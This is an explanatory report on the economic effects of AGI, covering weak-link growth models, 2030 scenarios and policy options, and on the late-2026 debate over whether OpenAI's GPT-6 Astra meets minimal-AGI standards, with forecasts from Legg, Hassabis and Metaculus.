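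The same arithmetic shows why AI can transform an occupation long before it reaches minimal AGI, since most occupations depend on a small selection of cognitive tasks. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) gives the examples of typists, travel agents and lift operators, who were once common and whose tasks are now mostly done by software and simple machines without anything like general intelligence. An AI system well short of Legg's standard could likewise displace translators, provided that it handles nearly all of their work and its mistakes are rare or easy to find.

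### From one job to the whole economy

Economists extend the bottleneck argument by treating the economy as many tasks that can partly substitute for one another. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how readily firms and customers switch between tasks as relative costs change. If σ is below 1, every task is essential to some degree, because having more of one can't fully make up for a shortage of another. Economists call such tasks "weak links".

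Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP. If the amount of other work stays the same, output is multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

At σ = 0.5, this formula is the same as the one for a single job, with s in place of f. Software is about 2% of GDP, so infinitely productive AI programmers would raise GDP by only about 2%. Jones and Tonetti also apply the formula to all cognitive labour, which they take to be a third of GDP. At σ = 0.3, the value they prefer, GDP rises by just under 20%. At 0.5 it rises by 50%, and at 0.75 it more than triples. At 1, the weak links disappear and output has no limit.

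Some of the gains are small because the formula includes no new work by the displaced workers. If they all moved into the remaining human work and did it as well as the people already there, the gain at σ = 0.3 would be close to 50%. But a software engineer, for example, may need years to become a competent electrician.

Tasks that AI can't do become scarcer relative to everything else, so the people who do them tend to earn more. Within an occupation, the effect depends on which tasks AI takes over. Korinek and colleagues cite research by David Autor and Neil Thompson, who found that automating an occupation's less expert tasks raises the wage for the remaining work, while automating its expert tasks lowers it. An accounts clerk might earn more if AI did her data entry and left her to settle disputes with suppliers, but less if it did the reverse.

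Weak links delay growth from AI more than they delay harm. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth can't accelerate much until AI has taken over the vast majority of links, but that breaking a single link can be very damaging. An AI that was superhuman only at software engineering would add little to GDP, yet someone could use it to hack the financial system.

### Estimates for 2030

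Korinek and colleagues work through three scenarios for the United States. They define "cognitive occupations" as management, professional, sales and office jobs, which employ 62% of American workers. The GDP and wage percentages for each scenario are relative to a 2030 in which AI has no effect.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks AI does | 4% | 12% | 30% |
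| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other occupations | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment rate | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Workers' share of national income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In the substantial scenario, AI is capable of affecting 30% of tasks by 2030, and firms use it in 40% of the cases where they could. It makes that work about 57% more productive, a gain of 0.45 on the logarithmic scale the model uses. Labour starts with 60% of national income, so productivity across the economy rises by roughly

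0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.2%

GDP rises by more than that because firms also invest in more capital, such as chips and data centres.

Most of the gain goes to the owners of that capital. In the extreme scenario, total labour income is almost the same as it would have been without AI, while income from capital is 81% higher. The outcome for workers depends heavily on how quickly the economy can build more capital. If building it is much harder than Korinek and colleagues assume, the average wage in the extreme scenario is 9% lower than it would have been without AI, instead of 10% higher.

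Korinek and colleagues don't say how likely each scenario is. They start from an estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that firms used it in about 10% of those cases, so it did 1.4% of the economy's work. To reach the extreme scenario, that share would have to grow about twentyfold in three and a half years.

### Slow adoption or rapid change?

Economists who expect small effects emphasise how long new technologies take to spread and how much work AI can't yet do. The modest scenario is slightly above a 2025 estimate by Daron Acemoglu. Jones and Tonetti find that if AI continues the historical pattern of automation, annual growth in income per person would rise only from 2% to 2.5% by 2075. In 2060, incomes would be 13% higher than if growth had stayed at 2%.

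They also model a world in which machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have. Growth then passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040, and income in the model becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always require people. If 5% of tasks always required people, infinite productivity at the other 95% would raise output only about 3.6-fold at σ = 0.3. After that, growth would slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5%.

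The two projections differ mainly in how much faster machines improve than people at the same tasks. The gap is 3.6 percentage points a year in the first and 9.5 in the second. Jones and Tonetti base these figures on the past, but their method relied on asking ChatGPT's research tool which tasks each industry had automated and when, which they call a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half what the tool reported, their estimate for the private business sector falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, so the historical record is weak evidence for either projection.

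People who expect faster change mostly dispute how long the weak links will last. Coey (2026) traces most of the disagreement to this question in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*. Replying to Jones in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, arguing that automation will come earlier than Jones expects. In February 2026, Catalini and colleagues expected AI to transform the global economy within 12 to 24 months, whether or not anyone called it AGI.

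Some economists with low estimates still take the larger possibilities seriously. In July 2026, Acemoglu joined more than 200 economists, executives and researchers in an open letter that asked governments to prepare for a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution", according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). Low estimates are consistent with the letter because an effect can be small by 2030 and enormous later.

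A system that passed Legg's test for minimal AGI would remove many of the weak links in office work at about the same time, but those in physical work would remain. Korinek and colleagues leave rapid progress in robotics out of their scenarios, which is largely why the scenarios don't extend beyond 2030.

### Ordinary labour and new science

Minimal AGI would add a supply of ordinary intellectual labour that companies could copy. Full AGI could also produce new science, which makes every worker and machine more productive. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models an economy with and without AI that does science. The results give only a rough idea of the difference between minimal and full AGI, because the AGI in his model can do every paid job, including physical work, which is more than Legg's minimum requires.

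Every copy of a minimal AGI needs computing power, which limits how many can run at once. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers could perform about 10^21 operations a second and that a human brain performs 10^16 to 10^18, so all the computers together would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. The estimate for computers dates from 2023 and capacity has grown since, and an AI may need far less computing than a brain to do the same job. Still, there might be too few copies of the first minimal AGI to replace most office workers immediately.

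In Restrepo's model, computing power eventually becomes abundant, and its cost limits wages. If $5 of computing can do an hour of bookkeeping, no employer will pay a person more than $5 an hour for it. Workers as a group still earn at least as much as they did before AGI, because they could ignore it and keep producing as before. This assumes that computing and human skill are the only scarce resources. If AI also competes with people for land and energy, wages could fall. Even if total wages rise, some workers can lose a great deal, and labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero.

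Without AI scientists, output in this model grows at the same rate as computing power, g. With them, it grows at

g × (1 + 1/β)

where β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Korinek and colleagues use a published estimate of about 3.1 for β. If computing power grew by 20% a year, the economy would grow by 20% without AI science and by about 26% with it. After twenty years, the second economy would be roughly three times as large as the first.

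The difference would be much harder to see in the first few years. Even in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, AI raises the stock of productive ideas by only 0.6% by 2030, because research still needs physical experiments and its benefits take decades to accumulate. They think this is probably an underestimate, since their model omits some of the ways better AI speeds up AI research.

These models also can't represent what is distinctive about full AGI. They treat the output of new ideas as depending on the amount of research effort, so enough ordinary researchers are equivalent to one Einstein. If a million competent assistants could never have found general relativity, the models understate the gap between minimal and full AGI. A minimal AGI would still help science if it cleaned data, ran routine analyses and filled in grant forms, because human scientists would have more time for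 the work it couldn't do.

A large supply of AI workers is also of limited use if they can't work together. Imas, Koh and Legg argue in *How and when does AGI transform the economy?* (2026) that AI will transform the economy only when it passes a threshold in coordination as well as in individual skill. In a note on the essay, Imas says that most benchmarks don't yet track coordination, which helps explain why the economy has changed so little while AI agents have improved so much. He expects the effects to appear in wages before they appear in employment or market structure. Beyond a certain point, better coordination could let companies grow far larger, because the difficulty of managing many people is one limit on their size.

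The essay defines minimal AGI by its effect on the economy, a different standard from the one Legg uses elsewhere. A system could do every cognitive task a typical person can do and still barely change the economy, if a hundred copies of it kept duplicating or undoing one another's work.

### Who would get the gains?

In the extreme scenario, the economy gains almost three times as much as workers in cognitive occupations lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined, would keep those workers' total income where it would have been without AI, but their model includes no mechanism that would bring about such transfers. Restrepo suggests either a universal income or treating computing power as a public resource and sharing its returns.

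Jacobs and Imas (2026) evaluate eleven policies in *Economic Policy for AGI*, an essay from the DeepMind Institute. They judge each policy by its effect on people's welfare and control over their lives, its feasibility, and whether it would still work if AI had a larger or smaller effect than expected. A longer Google DeepMind paper, also called *Economic Policy for AGI*, assesses 24 measures against outcomes ranging from mild disruption to an economy with no human labour. It recommends phasing policies in, starting with those that governments are least likely to regret, with a negative income tax at the centre. The assessment used an automated multi-agent method, so the reliability of the ranking depends on the agents' judgement.

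Under a negative income tax, people who earn less than a set amount receive money from the tax office instead of paying it. With a threshold of $40,000 and a rate of 50%, someone who earns nothing gets $20,000 and someone who earns $30,000 gets $5,000. If AI has little effect on wages, the policy costs about as much as it would without AI. If it cuts an office worker's pay from $50,000 to $30,000, her payments start without any new legislation. The policy would be hard to fund, because payments would rise just as wages, which governments tax heavily, became a smaller part of national income. In the extreme scenario, much of the money would have to come from taxes on capital.

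## Has minimal AGI arrived, and if not, when is it expected?

By December 2026, AI had not met Shane Legg's definition of minimal AGI, which rules out failures that would surprise us in a person, but he thought it probably would before 2028. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had ended the press briefing for the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Legg replied within two weeks that this was premature.

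### What OpenAI claimed

Brockman's claim was vaguer than his closing words, because he said he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualifies (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). He expects that in a couple of years people will date AGI's creation to about this time. When a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, he described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*).

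Days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said on a podcast that AGI was "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term", according to Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026). Nvidia's Jensen Huang then wrote that AGI had arrived with Astra. None of these people is neutral. Nvidia is one of OpenAI's major partners, and Legg works for a competitor.

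Brockman pointed to Astra's ability to operate a computer, filling in forms and working through spreadsheets, often faster than a person could. He also pointed to ARC-AGI-3, a test in which an AI agent must work out the goal and rules of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. AGI Society reports that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its reasoning between requests. It also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of the levels. This is good evidence that Astra can learn quickly in a new situation, which sceptics had long considered a weakness of AI. But the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

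Unlike a clerk who works out a good filing system and keeps using it, Astra may also lose what it learns. *GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports that Astra invents notation to keep track of a puzzle and then discards it, so Astra can't build on the notation in later tasks.

AGI Society also warns against crediting one system with another's achievements. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof within days of Brockman's remarks, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped formalise and check it. If the achievements of separate systems could be added together, MIRI's hypothetical Kludge AI would have a claim to be AGI too.

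### The case that AGI is already here

Some researchers think AGI arrived years before Astra. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford University made this claim about the language models of 2023. Musser explains that Agüera y Arcas regards language as an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that mastering it gives a machine access to a much broader range of abilities. In people, language is a separate faculty, so someone who loses the ability to speak through brain damage can still play chess or compose music. Agüera y Arcas sees no such separation in language models, whose reasoning and language developed together. Users can ask these models to do almost anything, and the models can use other programs for tasks they do poorly.

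This is a good argument about generality, but not about skill. Legg could accept it and still not count a chatbot as a minimal AGI if it attempts every office task but gets half of them wrong.

The consultancy Forrester claims in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that current systems are a barely competent form of AGI. It wrote down its criteria in August 2025, a year before Astra's release, so it is harder to accuse the firm of adjusting them to fit the model. Forrester argues that critics keep moving the standard for AGI towards superintelligence. One of its examples is Gary Marcus, who helped write *A Definition of AGI* but now prefers a list of ten tasks that he drew up with Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher. Marcus and Brundage would treat success on eight of the ten as strong evidence of generality, but Forrester considers several of the tasks closer to superintelligence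 than to AGI. Marcus himself accused Legg of lowering the bar in 2023.

### The case that it isn't

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age he was confident that someone could find something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is probably right. Two months later, Astra's successor got 7.6% of the questions wrong on Google DeepMind's exam of easy tasks, although a fair test of Walsh's claim would also require eight-year-olds to take the exam.

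Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to OpenAI's definitions. What counts as "economically valuable" work depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward. OpenAI's other definition, "generally smarter than humans", doesn't specify which humans or at which tasks. She concludes that Astra hasn't achieved AGI because no definition is stable enough to judge it by. But without a stable definition, nobody can show that Astra isn't AGI either, so her argument better supports withholding judgement than answering no.

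Legg told the Financial Times that Astra does impressive things but doesn't seem to meet even OpenAI's own standard of outperforming people at most economically valuable work, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese account of the interview. The evidence from paid work mostly supports him. Astra completed only about a fifth of the projects in the Remote Labor Index, and Epoch AI would have rejected or revised all of its work. OpenAI's models have done better on GDPval, but people wrote the instructions.

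Google DeepMind opened the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays and debate about AGI, at about the time of the interview. Legg and Demis Hassabis are two of its three directors. The institute's launch essay acknowledges that current systems still fail at some basic tasks but predicts that developers will close those gaps soon, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*. By Legg's definition, those failures mean that minimal AGI has not yet arrived, because a minimal AGI can't fail at such tasks.

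Other objections have less to do with minimal AGI. Joscha Bach, a researcher who adopted the term AGI early on, told Musser that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the entire internet and would learn from far less text than people do. His standard concerns how efficiently a system learns, while Legg's concerns what it can do afterwards. Ben Goertzel, who has been using Astra, says it only does things he could do himself, but faster, and lacks a creative spark. This counts against full AGI. But his description is at least consistent with a system that can do everything he can, which would easily meet a standard based on the typical person.

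虎嗅网 argues that AI has not crossed the threshold, because the disagreement would have ended if it had. This seems wrong, because Agüera y Arcas and Legg have different thresholds and could disagree about a system even if they had identical test results. Its example of an AI running a small shop in San Francisco is more persuasive. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave indiscriminately and lost $62,000 in four months. The loss alone wouldn't mean that the AI failed Legg's test, since most people have never run a shop, but the missed rent is stronger evidence because most adults know they have to pay rent on time.

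### The clause in Microsoft's contract

Until recently, an announcement like Brockman's could have had large legal consequences. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, Microsoft's rights to use OpenAI's technology excluded AGI, and OpenAI's board could decide when the company had built it. A declaration would have cut Microsoft off from the most valuable models, so OpenAI had a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft had a reason to dispute it.

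In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to confirm any declaration of AGI. Microsoft also secured rights to OpenAI's models until 2032, including any developed after AGI. The companies have since revised the agreement again, replacing the AGI trigger with fixed terms, according to 虎嗅网. Brockman was referring to this change when he said at the briefing that AGI was no longer a contractual matter.

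Siegler concludes that the change left OpenAI with nothing to lose by using the term AGI for marketing. The change also removed the only arrangement under which outsiders would have had to choose a standard for AGI and apply it to a real system, with billions of dollars depending on the answer.

### Forecasts for the lower standard

Legg has given even odds of AGI by 2028 for years. He told Dwarkesh Patel so in 2023, and in September 2026 he told the Financial Times that he still held that view about minimal AGI. A forecaster who keeps the same odds as the deadline approaches is becoming more optimistic, because less time remains. If "by 2028" means by the end of that year, and the monthly chance of AGI were constant, a 50% forecast in October 2023 would have fallen to about 26% by September 2026, given that AGI hadn't arrived. Legg presumably expected the monthly chance to rise as AI improved,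 so he changed his mind less than this calculation suggests.

On 25 November 2026 he raised his estimate, putting the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at over 50%, provisionally 65%. That deadline was only 13 months away. If his earlier forecast ran to the end of 2028, he had also brought the deadline forward by a year.

In 2020, a Metaculus user named Anthony posted a question about "weakly general" AI. A companion question covers a stronger "general" AI. Each question has four criteria, and a single system must meet all four.

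| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a Turing test like the one for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, against judges trying to expose it |
| Knowledge and language | Score 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences with a pronoun that takes common sense to interpret | Score 90% on average, and at least 75% in every subject, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam |
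| Mathematics or programming | Reach the 75th percentile of students in SAT mathematics | Solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt |
| Practical skill | Explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play | Assemble a complicated model car from written instructions |

In March 2026 Ethan Mollick suggested that models had already met three of the weaker criteria and only the Atari game remained, according to Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026). Even those three are open to dispute. Nobody awards the Loebner Prize any more, so someone has to decide which conversation test is equivalent. The SAT criterion also allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, which outsiders can't check. Forecasters are predicting when one system will meet all four criteria, whatever anyone calls it, so the question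 is still open even though Microsoft researchers saw "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 in 2023. Some forecasters have asked why those sparks didn't settle it. The answer depends partly on when someone tests a leading model on the 1984 Atari game under the required conditions.

That may explain why the median date has moved back and forth. It was October 2027 in Anthony's question a year ago, June 2028 by Metaculus's count in June 2026, and September 2027 in a later Metaculus list. AI improved throughout that period, so the move to a later date can't reflect a decline in the models' conversation or mathematics.

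### Forecasts for higher standards

In December 2025 Legg expected full AGI to arrive three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrived at the end of 2027, full AGI would then come between late 2030 and late 2033. He gave that interval before he raised his estimate for minimal AGI, so he may have shortened it since.

Hassabis expects AGI sooner than that, although he requires the full range of human cognitive abilities. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports on an October profile in which he gave a range of two to three years, or roughly late 2028 to late 2029. Earlier in 2026 he had said three to five years, and some outlets quote longer ranges from February. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used an intermediate standard in January 2025, when he expected AI to surpass nearly everyone at nearly every task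 by January 2028 at the latest.

The median forecast for the stronger Metaculus question has moved much more steadily than the weaker question's. It was June 2033 in October 2025, February 2033 in June 2026 and November 2030 later that year. By early December 2026 it was 15 April 2030, according to Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised*. Forecasters on that question list a November update from the AI Futures Project among the reasons to expect general AI sooner. The project's authors now think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.

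The model car makes this an odd standard for a report on cognitive ability, because a system could match every human thinker and still fail to assemble the car. In a separate Metaculus question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will follow weakly general AI by 28 months. Counting from September 2027, that gives January 2030, ten months before the date the same list gave for general AI. Far fewer people answered the superintelligence question, which may account for some of the inconsistency. But if general AI must be able to assemble a model car, it also makes sense to expect superintelligence first.

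AI researchers gave much later dates in a 2023 survey, the most recent large one discussed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The respondents had not seen any of the progress made since 2023.

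### Definitions or progress?

The table sorts these forecasts by standard.

| Standard | Forecaster | Made in | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lower** | | | |
| Typical person's cognitive tasks | Legg | November 2026 | 65% before 2028 |
| Four criteria, including an Atari game | Metaculus | Second half of 2026 | Median September 2027 |
| **Higher** | | | |
| Full range of human cognition | Hassabis | October 2026 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |
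| Full range of human cognition | Legg | December 2025 | 3–6 years after minimal AGI |
| Four harder criteria, including a model car | Metaculus | December 2026 | Median April 2030 |
| Every task, better than people | AI researchers | 2023 | Median 2047 |

The same people give dates that are years apart depending on which standard of AGI they are forecasting. In the Metaculus list that shows both questions, the medians are three years and two months apart. For Legg, the gap is three to six years.

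Forecasts also depend on expected progress, even when the standard is fixed. In the same list, the middle half of the forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036, a range of eight and a half years. That range reflects both each forecaster's own uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters, but not different criteria. Legg and Hassabis also differ by more than their definitions can explain. They direct the same institute, and both mean the whole range of human cognition, yet Hassabis's range ends about a year before the one implied by Legg's interval begins.

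So beliefs about progress seem to affect predicted dates at least as much as definitions do. Sarma and colleagues likewise find that people with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data often disagree widely about timelines.

The survey of researchers looks like a counterexample, since changing the question moved the median date by 69 years, but most of that gap probably reflects how people respond to the wording. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to the difference between being able to automate work and actually doing so, but both questions told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. One question asked about tasks and the other about whole occupations, and a machine that can do every task better than people should be able to do every occupation too. The likely effect of wording is a good reason not to rely on either date.

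Definitions matter more to the question of whether AGI is already here. In September, Brockman, Agüera y Arcas and Legg had much the same public evidence about what the models could do, and a large part of their disagreement was about how much capability is enough to count as AGI.

### How have past forecasts done?

Nobody can say how accurate AGI forecasts are, because none of the main forecasting questions has resolved. Forecasts about narrower measures of progress have resolved, and most predicted slower progress than occurred. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of progress with his own predictions and those of several groups. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

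The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, the median forecast of over 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had put the chance of AI solving such a problem by the end of 2027 at 7%. He had also predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026. AI reached 40% a year before that date and 94% by September 2026.

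Todd blames part of his error on the choice of trend. Progress had sped up after 2024, and he couldn't tell whether the faster rate would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the faster trend continued. Other forecasters also underestimated how quickly METR's time horizons would grow. Most expected the 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it reached that length in April.

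Forecasters underestimated what AI can do, but their forecasts about the economy were closer. Most expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by December. But Todd's forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may turn out too high.

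This record favours earlier dates for minimal AGI, but it doesn't show how much earlier. The measures Todd scored improve when models get better at well-defined problems, while Legg's test depends on the worst remaining weakness. A model can gain 60 points on FrontierMath and still fail to keep track of an invoice. Progress was also unusually fast during the 18 months, so forecasters who correct for their errors could now predict too much progress. Todd says, however, that his forecasts improved after he made the correction at the end of 2025.

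The leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect progress too early, though only slightly. Todd's rule of thumb is that what they expected within six months took six to eighteen months, or up to three times as long. If the same factor applied to longer forecasts, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine, and his version of AGI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035.
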